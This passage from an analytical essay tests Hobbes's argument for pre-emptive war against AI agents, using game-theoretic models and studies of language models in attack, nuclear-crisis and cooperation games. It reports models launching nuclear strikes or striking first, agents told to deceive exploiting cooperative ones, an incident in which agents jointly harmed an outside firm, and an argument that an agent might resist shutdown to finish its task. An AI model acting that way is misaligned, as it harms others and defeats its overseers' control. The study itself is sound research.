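The four positions so far share the premise that agents without a common enforcer face the problem Hobbes described, but differ on how to solve it. A fifth position is that AI agents do not face this problem, because Hobbes derived war from particular facts about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of these facts: people are similar enough that nobody is invulnerable, most have a very strong desire to live, their benevolence is limited, and they are sensitive to slights.

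Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, argued that Hobbes's account of human nature is "strikingly applicable" to AI agents. He meant agents that each learn by trial and error to maximise only their own reward. Programmers had made those agents separate and self-interested, which makes the fit less surprising. Agents built on language models get their goals from training and from their owners' instructions, so one has to check each of Hobbes's premises against them separately.

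### Owners, platforms and courts

People in Hobbes's state of nature have no authority over them. Most AI agents, by contrast, have an owner who can switch them off, and they work on platforms that can exclude them. The owner usually lives in a country with courts.

Courts can even do more for agents than for people. No court can bring back the dead, but money can make up for much of what an agent can lose. If courts reliably compensated the owners of betrayed agents, a cooperator would lose little from betrayal, and modest agents could tolerate many more aggressors. This would work even if a case took months, since most owners can wait for their money.

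But other agents may still have good reason to fear an agent whose owner is subject to a government, because a court has to identify the attacker and have power over its owner. An agent on an open network may deal with thousands of others in a day, some owned abroad and some registered under untraceable names. A court that compensates one victim in ten reduces the expected loss by only a tenth. Owners may also fail to control their own agents. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of agents in a company's internal test jointly did something nobody had asked them to do and harmed an outside firm.

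### Unequal agents

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes bases the equality of people's minds largely on experience, which "equal time equally bestows on all men". AI agents do not get their abilities this way. One model may have had a thousand times as much training as another, and its owner may be able to run a thousand copies of it. If weak agents could not endanger strong ones even by conspiring, the strong agents would have no need to strike first, and the weak ones would gain nothing by doing so.

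But inequality that extreme would probably produce an enforcer rather than peace without one. Hobbes allows that a sovereign can gain power by force, such as by sparing defeated enemies in return for obedience. An AI agent strong enough to protect and punish all the others would be a common enforcer, whether or not the others had agreed to it.

Moderate inequality may be more dangerous. Suppose a side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total strength. An agent ten times as strong as each of the others would beat any one of them in ten fights out of eleven, but eleven of them together would beat it slightly more than half the time. Both sides therefore have a reason to move first, the strong agent by attacking and the others by combining. Copies of one model might combine more easily than the human plotters Hobbes described.

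A related objection is that AI agents resemble states more than individuals, and Hobbes thought states suffer less from anarchy. An agent with money in reserve that runs on a firm's guarded servers is a little like a king behind his forts, while one on its owner's laptop is closer to the lone farmer. Even for the first kind of agent, the comparison implies less misery but not necessarily less war. Hobbes writes that cities and kingdoms enlarge their dominions "upon all pretences of danger, and fear of invasion".

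### Agents with backups

If an attacker deletes an agent, its owner may be able to restore it within minutes. An agent that would lose only those minutes has little reason to fear other agents, and so little reason to attack them first.

A backup restores the agent but not everything the agent was looking after. It cannot make a leaked password secret again or recover money that a thief has spent. Hobbes's argument depends on how much of this damage the owner can undo. An agent may also guard its task as strongly as a person guards their life. If it has a job to finish by Friday, it has a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down on Thursday, even if it places no value on its own existence.

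Hobbes also lists fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace, ahead of the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of getting one by work. An agent indifferent to deletion has less reason to seek a truce, and an enforcer would have to threaten the agent's task or its owner's money instead.

Backups also reduce the harm an attacker suffers from fighting. In the earlier model of attacks that eliminate the victim, if fighting lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and it has a 75% chance of winning, it attacks only if its discount factor is above 0.75. If a backup shrinks that loss to 0.2, the agent attacks whatever its discount factor is. But victory is worth less if the victim also has a backup, because the victim would not stay eliminated. So backups favour peace most clearly when everyone has them and the damage is easy to reverse.

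### Glory

An AI agent seems to have little reason to fight over an insult. Hobbes says that bees cannot tell being wronged from being harmed, and that they take no offence as long as they are at ease. People, he says, are most troublesome when they are most at ease, because they then like to show off their wisdom. An agent that reacts only to losses would be like the bees in this respect.

A population of AI agents that did not seek glory would not necessarily be peaceful, because competition and distrust would remain. In Schaefer and Sohn's model, agents that care only about their own money always defect.

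An owner can also reintroduce glory by accident. Suppose an owner runs two agents and keeps whichever earns more, so that only the gap between them counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap is 0 if both cooperate or both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator finishes 3 ahead. Mutual cooperation is then no better for either agent than mutual defection, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement, and neither repeated dealings nor open code can help. Developers rank models against one another, and some training methods reward an answer for being better than the alternatives. This is a reason to check whether models care about rank when they deal with other agents, but it does not show that they do.

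A language model might also avenge insults simply because it learned from human writing, which is full of people doing so. Other agents would have the same reason to fear it even if it had nothing like pride.

### Shared goals

Hobbes's bees live in peace mainly because what is good for each bee is also good for the group. Some AI agents may share interests in the same way. Long notes that even agents with identical interests, such as those working for one user or organisation, may have to make decisions separately for practical reasons.

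Agents' goals do not have to overlap completely to remove the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent gives its partner's payoff a fraction s of the weight it gives its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2s and defecting is worth 3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1 + s. Cooperating is better in both cases if s is above one half, so agents that care about each other more than half as much as they care about themselves have no dilemma.

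Being copies of one model does not automatically take agents out of Hobbes's situation. Two copies instructed to "increase the balance in your account" have identically worded goals, but their interests are opposed if they compete for the same customers. Hobbes thinks quarrels start when two parties want the same thing and cannot both have it. Agents that do share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. Hobbes says that bees find no fault with how the hive is run, while many people think they can govern better than the rest.

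Shared goals also don't extend beyond the group. If 1,000 agents belong to ten owners and each owner's agents get along, there are still 45 pairs of groups that may come into conflict. Hobbes describes small families that lived by robbing one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that competition, distrust and glory may be as disastrous among small groups as among individuals. The agents in the July 2026 incident worked together, and their cooperation harmed an outsider.

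### Leaving

Rousseau rejected Hobbes's picture for another reason. Hermitary's *Rousseau on Solitary Human Nature* quotes his description of a natural human who eats under an oak, drinks from the first brook and falls asleep under the same tree. Such a person can walk away from a dangerous stranger. Hobbes's people never seem to have that choice, and neither do the agents in the two-choice games above.

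In the assurance game, a good enough exit stops modest agents from attacking. As before, a modest agent gets 3 from mutual peace, 2 from attacking a peaceful neighbour and 1 from a fight, and loses L if it is attacked while peaceful. It can now also leave and get x for certain. If it thinks a neighbour that stays will cooperate with probability p, attacking is worth 1 + p. Attacking beats cooperating only when p is below (1 + L)/(2 + L), so whenever an agent would prefer attacking to cooperating, attacking is worth less than 1 + (1 + L)/(2 + L). If x is at least that large, no modest agent attacks, however much it fears its neighbour.

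| Loss L to a betrayed cooperator | Trust needed to cooperate | Value of leaving that ends attacks from fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 90% | 1.9 |
| 98 | 99% | 1.99 |

Leaving never has to be as good as mutual peace, which is worth 3. An exit worth 2 is enough even when L is enormous. Frightened agents leave instead of attacking, and any agent that stays to exploit others runs out of victims.

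Leaving brings a poor kind of peace, because agents that have left do not trade, and Hobbes's complaint that nobody builds or sails would still hold. An agent whose job is to buy and sell cannot leave without failing at it. It also depends on servers, electricity and data that others supply, so it cannot support itself alone. Leaving works well against dishonest partners but less well against violence, since an attacker can still break into an agent that refuses to deal with it.

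Rousseau also complained that Hobbes had an unrealistic view of human nature. If people's desires and abilities change with the way they live, then imagining a state of nature where these are fixed cannot settle whether people need a government. This objection is stronger for AI agents, because developers and owners choose many of the agents' goals.

### Hiding and striking in the Dark Forest

An agent that leaves is safe only if nobody comes after it, so it may have to hide as well. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) applies this idea to civilisations in space. Each wants above all to survive, and they keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. None can tell whether another is friendly, so each keeps silent and destroys any other it finds.

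changkun, in *Dark Forest Theory*, turns the story into a game and proves, with computer-checked proofs, that the two axioms about survival and growth are not enough. The argument needs five more conditions:

- no power can enforce agreements;
- nobody can verify anyone's intentions;
- messages take a very long time to arrive;
- a weak civilisation may become strong before anyone notices;
- striking first can bring an advantage.

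Even then, the case for hiding is much stronger than the case for striking. Hiding is worthwhile whenever the extra risk from being visible, multiplied by the loss from extinction, exceeds the benefits of being visible plus the burden of hiding. If the loss is large enough, this is nearly always true.

Suppose a strike destroys its target with probability q, and the target of a failed strike hits back with the same chance of success. If the other side strikes with probability r, waiting is fatal with probability rq, and striking is fatal with probability (1 − q)q. If the other drawbacks of striking are negligible compared with extinction, striking is better only if r is above 1 − q. Suppose also that one civilisation in ten attacks regardless. If strikes succeed 80% of the time, the threshold is 20%, so it is an equilibrium for the other nine to hold back, though striking is safer for a civilisation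 with no idea what the others will do. If strikes succeed 40% of the time, the threshold is 60%, and holding back is safer for such a civilisation.

AI agents meet only some of the five conditions. They can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, which lets them deal with each other repeatedly, and they can sometimes check each other's code. A backup may also make destruction only a moderate loss. In changkun's model, mutual striking is an equilibrium only if the loss an agent takes by striking is less than q² times the loss from extinction. With q at 80%, an agent that loses 1 by striking has no reason to strike unless it would lose more than about 1.56 by being destroyed. The argument therefore applies best to agents that can do each other irreparable harm and cannot inspect each other.

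### Agents that nobody has seen

Once two civilisations find each other, the game has only those two players, as in most of the first-strike models above. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that this leaves out other civilisations. Seeing one nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen, and that something has kept them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, each would think an attack unlikely and neither would need to strike.

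That is an optimistic guess about the unseen parties. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks what an agent can conclude without it. The agent has located another agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. It wants only to survive as long as possible, and it can never be certain that its list of nearby agents is complete. Dam calls this an open roster and mentions open networks of autonomous agents as one place where it arises.

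The clearest example is also the most favourable to striking, because the other agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step. Its attacks succeed 99% of the time, and a strike against it succeeds 90% of the time. If no attack on it succeeds, the deciding agent has a 90% chance of surviving each step. Over three steps, counting the present one, it can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of 0.722.

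Now suppose there is also an unseen agent. In the worst case for striking, this agent destroys the aggressor either way, then helps the first agent if it waited and attacks it if it struck. Waiting is then better by nearly 0.9 steps. If the chance of this case is w, striking has the higher expected value only when 0.722(1 − w) > 0.9w, or when w is below about 0.445.

The limit falls as the agent looks further ahead. The agent can gain only so much by removing one enemy, because its own survival is uncertain, but an unseen helper could keep it alive for the whole period.

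| Later steps | Highest chance of an unseen agent acting at which striking is surely better | The same, if unseen agents never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The 0.039 figure depends heavily on the possibility of a helper that can make survival almost certain, but the limit of one half still applies to striking and to doing nothing when there is no help.

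Above the limit, striking may still be the best choice, but some belief about the unseen agents would make another course better, so the facts about the aggressor are no longer enough to decide. Unseen agents can also make a strike more attractive. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker, which attacks it first. This makes a strong attacker less sure of finding the striker alive, so it goes elsewhere. The striker survives for an expected 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

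This is a serious problem for arguments that a frightened agent should strike first. They compare what a neighbour will do if struck with what it will do if left alone, and assume that nobody else will respond. Of the sixteen treatments Dam examined, ten assume a known set of players. Hobbes allowed for later attackers, but his remedy was to keep mastering others until no dangerous power was in sight. On an open roster, an agent that sees no such power may have missed one, so anticipation never makes it safe.

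The older results still hold where everyone who could act is known, as on a closed platform with a complete list of its members. An agent also has good reason to strike if it is confident enough that nobody else will act, or if it knows that every other course would destroy it. Delayed replies also help, since the limit in the six-step example rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen agent's reply can arrive before the fifth later step. Few agents on a fast network could count on such a delay.

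Arguments for restraint face the same difficulty, and Dam does not recommend a course of action. Collaboration can do better than striking or doing nothing, provided the agent knows its partner completely and no unseen agent would help it. With a reliable partner over sixty later steps, collaborating remains better than doing nothing as long as the chance that an unseen agent acts is no higher than 0.85. A public register of agents would therefore make partners easier to know, but it would also restore the case for striking first against a known aggressor, because it would rule out unseen witnesses.

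## Do language models strike first?

The positions first differ on what agents do when nobody can punish an attack. Hobbes argues that distrust alone is enough to make them strike first. AI agents should hold back, however, if they have little to fear from one another or expect to gain more from continued peace. Researchers have begun to test this by having language models play games in which they can attack or hold back.

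Counting attacks does not settle the matter, because an agent can attack from fear or for gain, and Hobbes's argument about modest agents depends on attacks from fear. An agent attacks from fear if it would leave its neighbour alone once it was sure the neighbour would do the same, and for gain if it would attack even a neighbour it knew to be peaceful. For a language model, these terms describe which facts change its choices and imply nothing about feelings.

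### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) has models play a game in which every agent simultaneously chooses to attack or do nothing each round, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. The best is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then both attacking. The worst is to do nothing while the other attacks. Games last at most ten rounds, but in the basic version the agents don't know how many rounds there will be. Each agent also records its reasons privately and can reread them in later rounds.

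Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting the agents post public messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played only against copies of themselves, with 20 games per model in each version and 320 in all. The table gives the share of games that ended in war, and the last row gives the number of agents that attacked.

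| | Basic game | Three agents | Ten rounds announced | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Agents that attacked | 79 of 160 | 149 of 240 | 132 of 160 | 41 of 160 |

The models differed greatly in how often their games ended in war. Over all four versions, the share was 96.3% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for Sonnet. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first round.

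War broke out in every game when the agents knew which round would be last, and many explained their attacks by reasoning backwards from that round. Sixty of the 80 wars began in round one, and only one began in round ten, the last. Chupilkin does not give the timing for each model, but the 20 later wars may all have come from Sonnet's 20 games. If so, its copies kept the peace for nearly seven rounds on average before one attacked.

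### What the third agent changed

A third agent could raise the war rate without making anyone more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini copies went to war 75% of the time, the rate expected if each copy attacks half the time, independently of the others. On the same assumption, groups of three should go to war 87.5% of the time, but they did so 95% of the time. The same calculation for all four models predicts war in 71% of three-agent games, about ten percentage points below the actual rate.

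The experiment's best evidence that distrust leads models to attack is that 62% of agents attacked in the three-agent game, up from 49% in the basic game. Fear explains this increase better than gain does. With three agents, an attacker gets the best outcome only if both neighbours are peaceful, while a peaceful agent gets the worst outcome if even one neighbour attacks. If an agent thinks each neighbour is 70% likely to hold back, independently of the other, the chance that both will is only 49%.

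### Messages that came too late

Public messages had the opposite effect, cutting the share of agents that attacked from 49% to 26%. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this doubtful. Agents could read one another's messages only in later rounds, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in round one. First-round wars therefore fell from 51 to 33 before any agent had read a message.

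Perhaps the prospect of talking made the game seem worth continuing, or the mere mention of messages prompted more cooperative reasoning. Among games that survived the first round, war was rare both with messages (one game in 47) and without them (one in 29). The experiment therefore leaves open whether exchanging messages before the first choice can calm frightened agents, as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

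In one message, a GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it a round in advance. This would have ruled out surprise attacks, but nothing bound either side to the rule. Nearly half of GPT-5's messages openly argued for attacking.

### Why these attacks need not come from fear

Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but in a single round its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent has reason to attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked. GPT-5's stated reasons mix fear with the prospect of gain. Its reason in one game was that attacking is the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", which is how Eggers thinks Hobbes's people would reason. Its reason in another was that attacking brings the best result against peaceful agents and avoids the worst against hostile ones.

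The prompt also leaves unclear whether agents collect a payoff in every round. Suppose they do, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and get nothing after the game ends. At a discount factor of 0.9, lasting peace is worth 20 and a successful attack only 3. An agent should then hold back if it thinks the chance of lasting peace is better than one in 18. Sonnet reasoned this way, describing an attack as giving up a stream of good outcomes for a single better one. An agent that counts only the last round's outcome should attack. So GPT-5 and Sonnet may have differed in how they understood the rules rather than in how much they trusted their partners.

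The agents' private explanations do not resolve this. Chupilkin sorted them by their main argument and classed 27.9% of those from the basic game, about 186, as precautionary. A peaceful game of ten rounds produces 20 explanations and a war in round one produces two, so only 79 of the roughly 666 explanations from the basic games went with an attack. More than 100 of the precautionary ones must therefore have come from agents that chose to do nothing, which means the explanations do not separate the attackers from the rest. Chupilkin also warns against treating them as a view into a model's mind.

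Two more features of the experiment limit what the results show about a population of agents. A victim can never strike back and no one else can shun the attacker, so the game leaves out the main reasons that theorists of repeated interaction give for keeping the peace. Each model also played only against itself, so Sonnet's perfect record in the basic game comes only from games between copies of Sonnet. In 25 of the 80 basic games, one copy attacked and the other did not, even though their prompts were nearly identical.

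### Games that pull fear and gain apart

The wording of the prompt probably matters as well. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about dangerous situations, each structured as a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. When the researchers reduced 490 prisoner's dilemmas to their payoffs, models chose the equilibrium move, defection, about 91% of the time. With the stories, when a model played against a copy of itself, both cooperated in 47% of cases. Chupilkin's prompt is much closer to the bare version, so it may have encouraged attacks that a realistic task would not.

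The benchmark also includes games that give an agent different reasons to defect: gain or fear in a prisoner's dilemma, only doubt about the other agent in a stag hunt (an assurance game), and only gain in chicken. The table shows how often pairs of copies of the same model reached the best joint outcome.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
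| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash seems to defect for gain, since it usually cooperates when it has nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator. GPT-5.2 seems closer to Hobbes's wary agents, because it failed most often when doubt about the other player was the only reason to defect. On average, the models also did worse when doubt was the only reason to defect than when gain was. However, the scoring makes the models look better than they are in chicken, the game where gain is the only reason, because it often counts one side giving way as equal to mutual cooperation.

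GPT-5.2 may not be striking first out of fear. Defecting in these stag hunts means taking a safe option of lower value, which is closer to leaving the hunt than to attacking another hunter. The stories also differ from game to game, so a model may be responding to the subject rather than to the payoffs. *NetworkGames* (2025) kept the setting abstract and gave its agents different personalities. In its stag hunt, cooperating was the better choice for any agent that thought its partner was more than one-third likely to cooperate. Yet agents cooperated just 53% of the time, only slightly more than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the stag hunt removes the temptation to exploit a partner.

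Another result from Cobben and colleagues is better evidence of gain as a motive. They added messages or binding contracts to the chicken stories. Models told that the other side would give way often pressed ahead. Because both sides did this, disastrous collisions rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. An agent that attacks only from fear would have become more peaceful after such reassurance.

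### Simulated nuclear crises

Real disputes offer more choices than attacking or doing nothing. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises lasting 329 turns in all. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one chosen, and the other side could not tell that this had happened.

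The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached three of the levels that Payne defines.

| | Nuclear use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice, while Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model made any of the eight concessions on offer. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

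These figures sound worse than they are, because a game lasted nearly 16 turns on average and a single severe action was enough for the game to count. A threat against cities also ranks above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat counts as having reached nuclear use.

The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side acted more forcefully took territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. The sides had no joint gains from peace, so this was closer to Eggers's contest over scarce food than to a meeting of modest agents. GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the situation. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would take everything, and GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike on the last turn by writing that the alternative was "certain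 strategic defeat". That justification reflects fear of losing, not fear that a neighbour who could have been left in peace is about to attack.

In one scenario that does address first strikes directly, Payne told both leaders that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn, explaining that the chance to pre-empt was closing. In a game against Gemini, Claude began by proposing to return all forces to their starting positions. It wrote that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it might cause the war it was meant to prevent. On turn four it chose to de-escalate, reasoning that both sides' defensive preparations could look like preparations to attack.

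So a model can understand Hobbes's argument for anticipation and still not act on it, at least for a while. Claude later built up enough force to win the game. In another scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing ground. By Hobbes's definition they may still have been at war, since each had shown it was ready to fight.

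### Other tests and newer models

Models recommend nuclear use much less often when they answer questions without an opponent or a score. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in various nuclear dilemmas and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

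The researchers also added two sentences to some prompts, one stating that the state's survival was in danger and one raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. If fear drove the models' choices, this should have had a large effect, but it significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats and use for only three of the eight models, and by no more than 8.3 percentage points. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so a model that recommends restraint once may recommend a threat the next time.

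Another way to test for fear is to remove the danger. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state on its last move in a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win. In one version, the adviser's side was already certain to win, holding 55% of a disputed resource to its opponent's 10%. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs in English. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was ahead or level, but launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing.

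GPT-5.2's launches cannot have come from fear of a counterstrike or of defeat. They fit Hobbes's description of a dominator, although a model following an instruction to win a board game may act differently elsewhere. Small changes in the prompt had large effects. When its side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs. When Touchent told the model to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%.

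*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested more recent models in a longer war game where each side could see only part of the map. The 15 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Players could offer peace without penalty, but they almost never agreed on it. Of the 36 matches played under the later, consistent rules, 78% ended with one side winning by a nuclear launch. A victory scored 3 points and an agreed peace only 1, so a player did better to launch even against an opponent it knew to be harmless. Ricci therefore attributes the pattern largely to the rules rather than to a failure of deterrence. The newer models clearly pursue a win when the score rewards one, but we cannot tell from this game whether they would attack a neighbour they would rather leave alone.

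### An experiment that would separate fear from gain

A better test would keep Chupilkin's simple choice and change only the payoffs. Agents would play a single round, so there would be no doubt about whether payoffs add up across rounds. They would read the same story in all four versions.

| Version | Attack a peaceful neighbour | Mutual peace | Mutual attack | Suffer an attack while peaceful | Reasons to attack |
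|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Gain and fear |
| Assurance game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Gain |
| No conflict | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Neither |

An agent that attacks in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken but not in the assurance game is attacking for gain. One that attacks in the assurance game but not in chicken is attacking to guard against being attacked. Attacks in the version without conflict would suggest that the agent has misunderstood the rules or is choosing at random. The story should describe a real task, such as two purchasing agents that can each lock the other out of a shared account, because a bare list of payoffs seems to encourage attacks by itself.

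The researchers could then measure how much trust each agent needs before it holds back. In the assurance game, they would tell the agent how likely its neighbour is to stay peaceful, and vary both that probability and the loss from being attacked. An agent that prefers peace should hold back only if the probability is above 50% with the payoffs in the table, or above 90% if a peaceful victim loses 8. At 70%, it should therefore hold back in the first case and attack in the second. An agent that attacks in both cases, even when told that its neighbour is certain to stay peaceful, is an unconditional defector.

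Repeating this with many language models and many instructions would measure the share of unconditional defectors and the level of trust that the other agents need, the two numbers that the Hobbesian models depend on. Pairs of different language models could then play without being told the odds, to show whether they actually trust each other that much.

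## Tests of repetition, open code and contracts

Retaliation, readable code and binding agreements might replace an enforcer, but the attack games mostly left them out. Other researchers have tested these substitutes, mostly in social dilemmas, games where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. If a substitute works, it matters whether the agents kept the agreement on their own or the experimenter's software enforced it.

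### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After that one defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again.

GPT-4's permanent refusal to cooperate after one defection looks like the retaliation that can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but its motive is less clear. When the researchers told it beforehand that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is exploitation rather than punishment. When they added one sentence to the prompt telling it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three.

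Because the models knew which round was last, backward induction also leads to defection in every round. These games therefore cannot show whether expecting future dealings makes a model cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested this by varying the chance that a match would continue. Their seven tournaments produced nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. In most tournaments, two language models competed against ten fixed strategies such as Tit for Tat, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase.

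Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received 0. With these payoffs, as with the earlier ones, permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The table shows how often the more advanced pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
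|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's choices roughly matched the calculation. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and both it and Tit for Tat had died out by the third of the five phases. Its high cooperation rates in the longer matches are poor evidence that retaliation works on it, because it apparently cooperates anyway. A population of such agents might be peaceful, but the peace would depend on their dispositions and would end if a few agents like Gemini joined. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

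A known deadline also changed which model did best in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline.

### Reading one another's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether language models can understand a strategy from its code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

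That is good enough for small stakes. If an agent in the assurance game is wrong about one in eight of the programs it trusts, it should stop cooperating once a betrayal would mean a loss of more than 6, twice the payoff from mutual peace. The programs in this test also came from a public library, whose contributors had no reason to disguise them.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each agent could then read the other's program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

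Whether the agents cooperated depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the second game, the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can take the other player's coins, and the owner loses 2 points for each coin taken. There the plain score-maximisers replaced both other types. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately.

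These results are limited evidence about the effect of open code, because a program that plays ten rounds can secure cooperation by retaliating, without reading its opponent's code. The models appear to have learned to write such programs. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma the models settled on simple variants of Tit for Tat. An experiment to isolate the effect of open code would need a single round, with the code visible in one version and hidden in the other.

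*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) comes closer. One player, the dictator, reads a short text describing the other player's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 made each decision by applying the dictator's own strategy text. Glass entered nine strategies and paired each with every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

The most successful strategy was to share only with those who would share in return. Eight of the nine strategies shared with it, while only the unconditional sharer shared with the strategy that always took everything. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, its rule allows either mutual sharing or mutual taking, and Claude chose sharing. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to get the same result.

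Two features of the game helped the conditional strategies. Players lost little by sharing, since receiving one share made up for giving five. And because Claude applied each text as written, no player could publish one strategy and follow another. The problem is harder with ordinary programs. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which entrants' programs could read each other's code, but the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

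Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether code written by language models could come with proofs that a machine can check. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved the outcome of every pairing among eight short programs, and an agent built on Claude models produced some of the proofs. AI agents can therefore check programs that are short and that researchers have designed to be checked.

### Four mechanisms in the same games

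*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, as it tested several mechanisms with the same six models in the same four games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The models played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

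- With repetition, the same agents met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, agents changed partners every round but saw each new partner's recent record. A second version added the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- A mediator was a program that chose for any agent that handed over its decision. It could, for instance, cooperate if everyone had done so and defect otherwise.
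- A contract moved points between the players according to what they did.

The table shows how much of the gain from universal cooperation the agents achieved. Zero means they earned what they would have if everyone had defected. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with three players, a price war between two sellers (the traveller's dilemma) and a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns.

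| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Price war | Trust game | Average |
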